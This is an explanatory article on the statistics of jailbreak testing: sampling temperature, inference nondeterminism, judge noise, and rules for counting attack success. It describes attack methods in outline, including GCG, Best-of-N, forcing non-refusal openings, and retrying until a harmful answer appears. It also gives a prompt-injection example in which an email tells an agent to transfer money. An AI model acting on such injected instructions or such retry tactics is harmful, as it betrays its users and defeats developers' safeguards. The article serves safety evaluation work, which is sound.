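# Measuring jailbreaks and alignment fixes across many sampled responses

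## Why does a model answer the same request differently?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to produce content its developer wants it to withhold. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses a wider definition that includes modifying the model itself. The developer wants a refusal, a response that declines the request. When a model refuses too rarely, the developer applies an alignment fix, a change in training, prompting or filtering that should make the unwanted behaviour rarer.

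Testers measure both jailbreaks and fixes by sending a model harmful requests and counting the harmful responses. The person, written rule or model that decides which responses are harmful is usually called the judge. In most published work, the judge is another model.

A model can refuse a request and later answer the identical request, with the same weights and settings. This is normal, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt (its output distribution). The software then randomly draws one response from that distribution (a sampled response) and shows it to the user.

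### How the software builds a response

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes how a model produces each one. The model takes in all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it has already written, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

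The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token gets 63.7% of the probability at T = 1, 86.9% at T = 0.5 and only 45.3% at T = 2. The bottom token climbs from 0.1% at the lowest of these temperatures to 7.9% at the highest. Setting T to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and always takes the most likely token. This is greedy decoding.

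Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The decoder draws each token using a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each possible token covers a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the decoder picks the token whose stretch contains the number. An algorithm generates these numbers from a starting value called the random seed. The same seed gives the same numbers, so a sampled response is repeatable if all other conditions also match.

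An invented example shows how this affects responses to a harmful request. Suppose only two opening tokens have any real chance: "I", which has a score of 3 and leads into "I can't help with that", and "Here", which has a score of 0 and leads into an answer. Suppose also that responses opening with "I" are never harmful, while 80% of those opening with "Here" are (the other 20% turn into warnings or nonsense).

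| Temperature | Opens with "I" | Opens with "Here" | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% |

A tester who uses greedy decoding sees a model that never fails. A user at temperature 1 gets a harmful response about once in 26 tries. Truncation changes the picture again: with top-p at 90%, the decoder drops "Here" altogether at temperature 1, because "I" covers 95.3% by itself, but keeps it at temperature 2. (The table holds the 80% fixed for simplicity. In a real model it would move too, since temperature acts on every later token as well.)

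At least in 2024, whether a safety-trained model refused a harmful request depended heavily on the first few tokens of its response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, and it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. Forcing safety-trained models to begin without a refusal raised their harmful share from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. If that is right, sampling one unlikely token at the start of a response can undo much of the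 training's effect. Their main examples were 7-billion-parameter models that are now old, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current systems.

### The success probability

The last column of the table above has a name. It is the success probability, p: the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt is harmful. "Success" here takes the attacker's side. As a formula, it is a sum over every response y that the model could give:

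p = Σ_y P(y) · h(y)

The probability p that a model gives a harmful response to a request is the sum of P(y)h(y) over every possible response y, where P(y) is the probability of y in the output distribution and h(y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The sum has too many terms to compute directly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations of just 20 tokens. Testers instead estimate p by drawing n responses and dividing the number of harmful ones by n.

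In these terms, a jailbreak is a prompt that raises p, and a fix is a change that lowers it. A jailbreak doesn't have to raise p to 1, nor does a fix have to lower it to 0, and talking as if they did causes a lot of confusion.

The value of p depends on the prompt, the model and the model's settings, because P(y) depends on all three. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack, GCG, against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only details that papers often leave out. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the conversation format that Meta recommends and on 85% with the default format of a popular software library. It succeeded on 71% when the model's numbers were stored at lower precision, and on 47% without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). These figures aren't values of p, because they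 are shares of requests on which at least one attempt worked. Part of the spread may also be luck, since GCG searches for attack text step by step. Even so, a 38-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is large for the same attack on the same model.

Temperature is one of these settings, and its effect is less tidy than my-table arithmetic would suggest.

Larsen (2025) found in *The Instability of Safety* that four open models complied with harmful prompts least often at temperature 1.0, the highest setting tried. Larsen suspects that responses at higher temperatures were often too incoherent to count as answers. Using a small set of prompts, Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

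### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

A model's responses to the same prompt still vary in practice under greedy decoding, even though the decoder always takes the top token and should in theory give the same response every time. Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant setup in research on jailbreak robustness.

The best-known measurement is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025). They asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

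The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. Adding the two 4s together first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A model computes the score of each possible next token from very long sums, and the order of those sums depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch because it is faster. A different batch size can lead the chip to split the sums differently, which changes the scores slightly. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but it can change when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe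 where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the scores swaps their order, and the model then chooses every later token based on a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences to the batch, which changes without the user seeing it. The lab rejects the more popular explanation, that parallel chips finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. When it replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. A separate speed test took 42 seconds with the new routines, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

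Most people who test commercial models can't switch such a mode on. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service still produced differences, though these were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) raises the concern that a prompt can still give one response when run alone and another in a batch. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider can also change the hardware, or update the model without announcing it or changing its name. An unannounced update is worse than rounding noise because the tester is then measuring a different p.

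A rounding error can flip a refusal only where the refusing and complying tokens are nearly tied, which should be uncommon. Larsen's results are consistent with that. He ran 876 harmful prompts with five seeds each. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of the prompts, depending on the model, got different verdicts across the five runs, compared with 12% to 24% at temperature 1.0. The judge caused some of the flips at temperature zero, including at least 9 of the 81 flips for one model.

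Thinking Machines Lab treat the variation as a bug that engineers should fix, while Joshi and colleagues think that forcing one answer per prompt hides rare but dangerous responses. Safety testers can reconcile the two positions, because making the rounding consistent doesn't require greedy decoding. They can keep the temperature at the level real users get, do the sums in the same order each time, and record the seeds, so that anyone with the same setup can repeat the random draws.

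### Where chance enters a test

Published success rates depend on the model's random sampling and often on random choices made by the attack as well. Best-of-N, one of four attacks that Monteuuis and colleagues tested, generates many random variants of a request and counts a success if any of them works, so a new seed produces a new set of variants. Across five seeds, most of their measured success rates varied by up to 20 percentage points. One Best-of-N setup varied by 50, partly because the evaluation used only ten prompts, so each prompt accounted for ten percentage points.

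Then the model draws its response. This is the part that p describes, with the rounding noise mixed in.

The judge that labels each response may also be a language model that samples its output, so its verdicts can vary between runs. Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate this with ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, where the judge labels each borderline response harmful half the time. The measured success rate can then fall anywhere from 70% to 100% with no change in the attack or the responses, and each extreme occurs one time in eight. Running the judge at temperature zero made its verdicts repeatable in their experiments, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. The LLM judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did little better than chance against 6,442 human-verified samples.

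A tester can separate the variation caused by the judge, the model and the attack by repeating one stage and holding the others fixed. Judging one stored response ten times shows how much the judge varies. Drawing ten new responses to one fixed prompt, with a judge that gives repeatable verdicts, shows how much the model varies. Rerunning the attack from scratch with new seeds, and drawing enough responses to each resulting prompt to average out the model's randomness, shows how much the attack varies. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, most papers report the result of a single seed as if it were fixed, so a reader can't tell an effective attack from a lucky run.

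## How often does one response give the wrong verdict?

Many safety tests draw a single response to each request and treat the verdict on that response as the verdict on the request. This can mislead testers both about prompts that rarely produce harmful responses and about prompts that usually do. If a prompt has a 0.1 probability of producing a harmful response, the tester will record it as safe nine times in ten, even though a user who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An attack prompt with a probability of 0.8 is a reliable jailbreak, but one time in five the tester will see a refusal and conclude that the attack doesn't work.

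The p = 0.1 prompt produces a harmful response one time in ten, so one response isn't enough to distinguish it from the p = 0.8 prompt.

Over a large set of prompts, these errors partly cancel. If a tester draws one response per prompt for 1,000 prompts that each have p = 0.1, about 100 of the responses will be harmful, so the measured average will be close to 0.1. But the tester flags a random subset of the prompts, and a second run would flag another 100 or so, with only about ten prompts flagged in both runs.

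Two responses to the same prompt get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 2% at p = 0.01, 18% at p = 0.1, 32% at p = 0.8 and 50% at p = 0.5. So how often verdicts differ in practice depends on how many prompts have a p well away from 0 and 1.

### Flips on plain harmful requests

Larsen found flips even at temperature zero in an experiment that used 876 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset, with no attack added. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and each answered every prompt 20 times across four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, as partial (some information, with warnings) or as compliance. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 runs.

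That range overstates how often the verdict on harm changes, because many of the flips were between refusal and partial. When Larsen recounted with two labels, the average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial responses counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals. Even then, a single differing response out of 20 counts as a flip, and some flips come from changing the temperature rather than from chance at a fixed setting.

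Judge error also inflates the count. For two of the models, Larsen had labels from a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and kept only the responses on which the two judges agreed. The share of prompts with flips fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen treats this 9.3-percentage-point drop as the most that judge noise could explain, but noise could explain somewhat more, since two judges can make the same mistake.

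Flips were much more common for some topics than others. Among 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen argues that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all, which seems right. The overall flip rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of topics in the test.

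Larsen then measured how often a small sample gave the same label as the majority of the 20 responses. One response matched the majority 92.4% of the time, and three matched it 95.0% of the time. With the temperature fixed, one response matched 94.2% to 97.7% of the time, but that majority came from only five runs, including the one being compared. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about releasing a model.

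The problem with this advice is that it relies on the majority label. If a model gives harmful responses to a prompt in 6 out of 20 runs, the majority label is "refusal", and a tester who sees one refusal counts as agreeing with it. Taking more samples and going by the majority makes a tester more likely to miss an occasional failure. The table shows Larsen's agreement figures alongside calculations for a prompt with p = 0.1.

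| Responses per prompt | Agreement with the 20-run majority (Larsen) | Chance that a majority vote flags a prompt with p = 0.1 | Chance that at least one response is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 0.9% | 41.0% |

A majority vote shows what the model usually does, but the last column matters more for someone who wants a harmful answer, because they can ask again. Larsen examined the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response. The median number of tries a user would need was two, and for 69% of the combinations it was five or fewer. These figures cover only the easier cases, because they exclude failures too rare to appear in 20 responses.

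### Flips on jailbreak prompts

Larsen's prompts were plain questions, and attack prompts may behave differently. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled attack prompts repeatedly while studying why a jailbreak made for one model often works on another. The ICLR conference published the paper in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

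They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack prompts. They drew ten responses to each prompt from 20 open models at temperature 0.6. The judge, GPT-4o-mini with a standard set of instructions, scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and useful). For each prompt, they subtracted the lowest of the ten scores from the highest.

The gap was zero for most prompts. For nearly one in five it was 1, the largest possible, meaning the same prompt had produced both a response with no harmful content and a completely harmful one. About a quarter had a gap of at least 0.75. Angell and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as a success, so every prompt with a gap that wide had scores on both sides of the threshold. A tester who sampled one response to any of these prompts could have reported either verdict.

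How likely the wrong verdict was is harder to work out, because one unusual response out of ten is enough to open the gap. If every prompt had p = 0.02, about 18% of them would produce at least one harmful response in ten, which is close to the published figure, and yet a single response would look safe 98% of the time. If instead a fifth of the prompts had p = 0.5 and the rest never varied, the chart would look much the same, but a single response to one of those prompts would be a coin flip. The chart can't tell these cases apart. (Its caption also leaves out which of the 20 models it covers.)

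Angell and colleagues call the highest score over the ten responses a jailbreak's success, and the average score its strength. An attack that works once in ten tries can have the same success score as one that works every time, but its strength will be much lower. The paper uses strength on one model to predict success on another.

### Are three samples enough?

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also recommend about three responses per prompt, but for a different reason from Larsen's. They measured the any-of-k rate, the share of requests for which at least one of k responses is harmful, for k from one to five. The rate rose most steeply at first, then began to flatten. They conclude that testing with one response "systematically underestimates jailbreak vulnerability" and that around three responses capture most of what a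 tester could observe.

Under an any-of-k rule, the rate can only rise or stay level, because an extra response can add a success but cannot remove one. The questions are how much the rate rises and whether the flattening means that the tester has found nearly everything.

The evidence for that is thin. The models were small: distilgpt2 (a compressed GPT-2), two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Gemma model. The judges were simple rules that looked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like wording. With three responses per prompt, Luo and Gowda found 16 successful outputs from distilgpt2 and four from Gemma. One more or one fewer from Gemma would have changed its rate by a quarter. They warn that estimates become unstable when harmful responses are rare. One output they present as a successful jailbreak opens with what reads like a restatement of the request,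 so the rules may have counted some responses that gave no real help as successes.

Even with better data, the advice would not work for rare failures. If each response has probability p of being harmful, the chance that k independent responses include at least one harmful one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Three responses therefore catch the failure 87.5% of the time at p = 0.5, 27% of the time at p = 0.1, and only 3% of the time at p = 0.01. For three responses to have a 95% chance of catching a failure, p has to be at least 0.63, and failures that frequent are easy to notice. Even repeating each unchanged request 100 times would miss the p = 0.01 failure more than a third of the time.

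The flattening curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a test have p = 0.7 and the other 90% have p = 0.001. The any-of-k rate would be 7.1% with one response, 10.0% with three and 10.4% with five. A tester would reasonably stop there because the curve had levelled off, but with 1,000 responses per prompt the rate would be 67%. By five responses, the tester has found most of the prompts that fail often, but has sampled too little to tell how many fail rarely.

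Three samples are still useful because they take little compute and will usually catch a jailbreak that works on most samples. At p = 0.8, one response misses the jailbreak 20% of the time, and three responses all miss it 0.8% of the time. Three is therefore a sensible number for checking whether an attack works reliably, but too few to support a claim that a model won't produce harmful answers.

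Every extra response gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) drew 12 million responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 400 requests and 100 variants of each, and had two judges label the same text. With the original judge, every request failed at least once. With the other, two requests never failed, and when both judges had to agree, 23 never failed. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all of one judge's "harmful" labels were false, and these false labels occurred on about 1.4% of responses.

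If a judge made errors at that rate on a prompt with p = 0.01, three responses would have about a 4% chance of including a false alarm and about a 3% chance of including a real failure. The tester would have to read the flagged responses to tell false alarms from real failures.

### Searching for the failure instead of waiting for it

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare response, because most draws are refusals in slightly different words. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) searched for the harmful response directly.

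Lin and colleagues picture all possible responses as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a token the decoder could pick next, and each complete path is one response. The tree has too many paths to check them all, which is also why nobody can compute p directly. Lin and colleagues define the "jailbreak oracle problem" as deciding, for a given model, prompt, judge and decoding setup, whether the tree contains a harmful response that is likely enough to matter.

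Their program, BOA, begins with ten ordinary random draws. If none is harmful, it explores the tree, prioritizing the branches a judge model rates as most promising over those the target model is most likely to take. It stops when it finds a harmful response or runs out of sufficiently likely branches, or after ten minutes.

Any particular long response has a tiny probability, even an ordinary refusal, so "likely enough" needs a definition. Lin and colleagues measure how probable typical responses of a given length are and multiply that by a factor ε. Their default is ε = 0.0001, which they describe as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 responses. That description is too simple, because the rule compares one exact response with other exact responses, whereas p adds up the probabilities of all the harmful responses in the tree. A prompt could have thousands of harmful responses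 that each fall below the cutoff but together make up a large p. It could also have one harmful response above the cutoff that a user would practically never see.

They tested eight open models on 128 harmful prompts, using each model's usual decoding settings, and compared BOA with plain random sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The table gives the share of prompts for which each method found a harmful response.

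| Model | Random sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The search did better on every model, but for six of the eight the gain was only three to five prompts out of 128, and luck could account for some of that. The clear exception is Llama 3.1 8B, where the number of prompts with a known failure rose from 15 to 31. For Qwen 3, it rose from 18 to 27.

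Lin and colleagues scored prompts written by automated attacks, first with greedy decoding, which gives one response per prompt, and then with BOA. On Qwen 3, 17 of the 128 prompts succeeded under greedy decoding, while BOA found harmful responses for 60. On Llama 3.1, the count rose from 32 to 50. The researchers conclude that many attacks that seem to fail under greedy decoding have still weakened the model's defences. That is plausible, but BOA shows only that a harmful response exists. Some of the 43 extra prompts on Qwen 3 may succeed on a third of ordinary samples and others on almost none, and that difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

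A verdict from BOA also applies only to the decoding settings used. BOA found failures for 24% of the prompts with Llama 3.1 8B's usual top-p sampling and for more than 90% with top-k sampling, which can let in very unlikely tokens.

When BOA finds no failure, the result is usually inconclusive. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found failures for 31 of the 128 prompts, ran out of time on 89, and finished the search without finding a failure on the other eight. On Llama 3.1 70B, whose refusals are shorter, it ran out of time on 53.

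The judge is another weak point. Lin and colleagues compared several judge models during development and chose the one that reported the most jailbreaks, but that judge could just as well have been the most lenient. A lenient judge distorts results more in a search than in random sampling, because the program examined nearly 10,000 sequences per prompt on average and steered towards those the judge scored highly. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only one sequence in 1,000, the search would have around ten chances per prompt to stop at a false alarm.

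In their conference slides, Lin and colleagues argue against random sampling with an example in which the first harmful response appears at sample 1,431. They state that "finite sampling cannot establish safety", which is correct if safety means that p is exactly zero. But a tester who had drawn 1,430 harmless responses could say with 95% confidence that p was below about 0.2%, assuming the judge missed no harmful responses. BOA can't provide such a bound because it doesn't visit responses in proportion to how often users would see them.

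## Which success rate answers which question?

Papers on jailbreaks usually summarize an experiment with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of tested requests on which the attack counts as successful. Researchers define success differently. Suppose three of ten responses to a request are harmful. One team would record a success because at least one response was harmful, another would record a failure because most weren't, and a third would record 0.3. Each rule answers a reasonable question, but for the same attack one can give 0.1% and another 99.9%.

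### Four counting rules

Take a set of harmful requests, each with its own attack prompt, and let p be the success probability of a prompt. Researchers can summarise the set in four main ways:

- The mean rate is the average of p over all the prompts. It is also the share of individual responses that a tester should expect to be harmful.
- The any-of-k rate, as before, counts a request if at least one of k responses is harmful.
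- The all-of-k rate is the share of requests for which every one of k responses is harmful.
- The share of prompts with p above one half shows how often the attack works on most samples.

The formulas for any-of-k and all-of-k come from multiplying probabilities. If the k responses are independent draws, the chance that all of them are harmful is p multiplied by itself k times. Each response has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all k are harmless is (1 − p)^k. In every other case, at least one is harmful. So for one prompt:

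P(at least one of k is harmful) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(all k are harmful) = p^k

A tester gets the rate for the whole set by applying the formula to each prompt and averaging the results. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives a different answer when p varies between prompts.

With k = 1, both formulas reduce to p. As k grows, the any-of-k rate rises and the all-of-k rate falls, so the mean rate always lies between them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the two as an upper and a lower bound on how well a system performs over repeated attempts. The bounds can be far apart, as when p = 0.8 and k = 10, where they are nearly 100% and about 10.7%.

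The all-of-k rule is strict. Most people would call an attack reliable if it worked nine times in ten, but its chance of working ten times in a row is only 35%. A model's most common answer can also be right when its all-of-k rate is low. At p = 0.6, the right answer is the most common one, but the chance of four correct answers out of four is 13%. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training models for formal reasoning, nevertheless treats a high all-of-k rate as equivalent to the right answer being the model's most common one.

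*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes G-Pass@k, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of k responses succeed. The threshold τ is adjustable. When it is close to zero, G-Pass@k is the any-of-k rate, and when it is 1, G-Pass@k is the all-of-k rate. When τ is 0.5, at least half of the responses must succeed, which is the nearest published rule to "works on most samples". Liu and colleagues designed the metric for mathematics problems, where success means a correct answer, but the formula works equally well when success means a harmful response.

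### Two attacks with the same mean rate

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Attack A has p = 0.5 on every request, while attack B has p = 1 on half of the requests and p = 0 on the rest.

| Rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 50% | 50% |
| Any-of-10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| All-of-10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Share of prompts with p above one half | 0% | 50% |

Attacks A and B both have a mean success rate of 50%. In attack A, each request has a 50% chance of working on every try, so almost every request produces a harmful response at least once in ten tries, and almost none does so all ten times. In attack B, half the requests always work and the other half never do, so repeating them makes no difference. A paper that reported only the mean rate would make the two attacks look identical.

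The last row of the table is sensitive to small changes in p. Attack A is exactly at the threshold, so raising its p from 0.5 to 0.51 would move its score from 0% to 100%. Chance also affects the measured score. A prompt with p = 0.5 gives at least five harmful responses out of ten 62% of the time, so a tester who used that rule would score attack A at 62% and attack B at 50%, and would wrongly conclude that A was more reliable. Requiring eight out of ten gives 5% for A and 50% for B, which correctly ranks B higher.

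Real models with similar typical performance can also differ a lot in consistency, as two models from 2024 show. Liu and colleagues drew 48 answers to each of a set of competition math problems and estimated the rates for k = 16. GPT-4o got at least half of the 16 answers right on 41.9% of the problems, and Mistral Large did on 39.4%. When all 16 had to be right, GPT-4o dropped to 22.2% and Mistral Large only to 32.9%.

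An attack with a much lower mean rate can also overtake one with a higher mean rate when k is large. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three programming problems. One system solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, a mean of 53%. The other has probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, a mean of 13%. The paper gives the crossover as roughly k = 20, but with these probabilities it occurs at k = 11. At k = 20, the second system has an any-of-k rate of 84% and the first has 67%, because the first almost never solves its hardest problem.

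### Estimating the rates from a limited number of responses

The formulas need p, which a tester can only estimate. The standard method comes from tests of code-writing models, where the any-of-k rate is called pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex, credits the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019). Kulal and colleagues generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any program passed the tests. Scores measured this way can vary a lot from run to run, so Chen and colleagues drew more than k responses per problem (200 for values of k up to 100) and averaged over all the ways of picking k of them.

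Let n be the number of responses drawn to a prompt and c the number that are harmful. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero if b is larger than a. The estimates for that prompt are:

any-of-k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-of-k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a tester draws ten responses, finds three harmful ones, and wants the rates for k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three responses from ten. In 35 of them, all three are harmless, so the any-of-3 estimate is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. Only one choice contains all three harmful responses, so the all-of-3 estimate is 1/120, or 0.8%.

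Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. If the n responses are independent draws, any k of them are too, so each group of k gives an unbiased estimate of what k attempts would produce. Averaging over the groups keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces the noise.

Putting c/n into the formula in place of p underestimates the any-of-k rate. In the example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, which is too low. It amounts to picking three responses from the ten with repeats allowed, and a repeated response gives the attacker no new chance. Chen and colleagues show that the underestimate is consistent, and the error is large when k is close to n. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the true any-of-10 rate is 65%, but a tester who drew ten responses and used the shortcut would get 49% on average. The shortcut overestimates the all-of-k rate,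 giving 2.7% in the example instead of 0.8%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the pass@k estimator: the responses are independent draws from the same output distribution, and n is reasonably large compared with k. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal breaks the first assumption, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A small n relative to k makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. When n = k, for example, the any-of-k estimate for one prompt can only be 0 or 1. Neither formula can estimate a rate for k = 1,000 from ten responses, because both require n to be at least as large as k.

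The all-of-k rate and its estimator come from tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent had to follow a company's rules, and argued that pass@k was the wrong measure for such work. A shop can't serve a customer ten times and keep the best attempt, as a programmer can with ten candidate programs. They called the all-of-k rate pass^k. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for about 25%.

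If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them in all eight attempts. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, it would have completed 61% of them in all eight. The observed rate was 25%, so its chance of success varied between tasks, and it completed some of them almost every time.

### Which rate fits which situation?

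The any-of-k rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry and can recognise a useful answer, where k is the number of attempts they can make. Attack A is much more dangerous than attack B in this situation. Anyone can recognise a refusal and ask again, and for some requests, such as abusive text, anyone can also tell whether the answer is what they wanted.

Technical requests are different, because a novice may not be able to tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters in programming. Codex-S, a further-trained version of their model, solved 37.7% of the problems with one response. With 100 responses and tests to show which ones worked, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers chose one of the 100 without the tests, by taking the response with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. So most of the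 gain from repetition depended on recognising success. An attacker who can't do that will have a success rate closer to the mean rate, though slightly above it because they can discard refusals.

Sometimes an attacker gets only one try. For example, an AI agent that reads a malicious email with instructions to transfer money will either make the transfer, which may be impossible to reverse, or refuse and perhaps alert the owner. The attacker's chance of success is that prompt's p. For a prompt chosen at random, the average chance is the mean rate, which is 50% for both attacks in the example. But an attacker who can rehearse on another copy of the same model can look for prompts that work every time. Attack B has plenty of these, while attack A has none. The all-of-k rate is useful here because it is high only when many prompts work every time.

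Developers have to be careful when they borrow these measures, because a "success" in a jailbreak test is a failure for the developer. A developer who wants a model to refuse a request every time needs k refusals out of k. The share of requests that meet this standard is one minus the any-of-k rate for harmful responses. Yao and colleagues' argument for using all-of-k in customer service therefore supports using any-of-k when the test counts harmful responses.

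With large numbers of ordinary users, the mean rate is the useful one, because it gives the expected number of harmful responses. A million requests with a mean rate of 0.1% should produce about 1,000 harmful responses. The any-of-k rate is almost useless here, since someone is nearly certain to get a harmful response eventually. Attacks A and B would do equal damage as measured by the mean rate, but B would be easier to deal with, because all of its harmful responses come from a fixed set of prompts that a filter could block.

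The average has to reflect how often people make each request. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three-quarters of the work is the first task, the mean rate is 35%. If the two tasks are equally common, the mean rate for the same agent is 50%. Safety benchmarks usually weight every request equally, and their lists are unlikely to match what users ask for, so a benchmark's mean rate shouldn't be read as a forecast of harm in use.

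### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons mix up these rates. They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survived on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those figures would not show that the new treatment was better if the first was survival after two years and the second was survival after three.

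Researchers at Microsoft treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which statisticians call an estimand, that researchers should define before they measure it. The definition has to specify which responses count as undesirable, which population of harmful requests the researchers care about, the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model, and a counting rule. An experiment then estimates the quantity with a limited list of requests and an imperfect judge.

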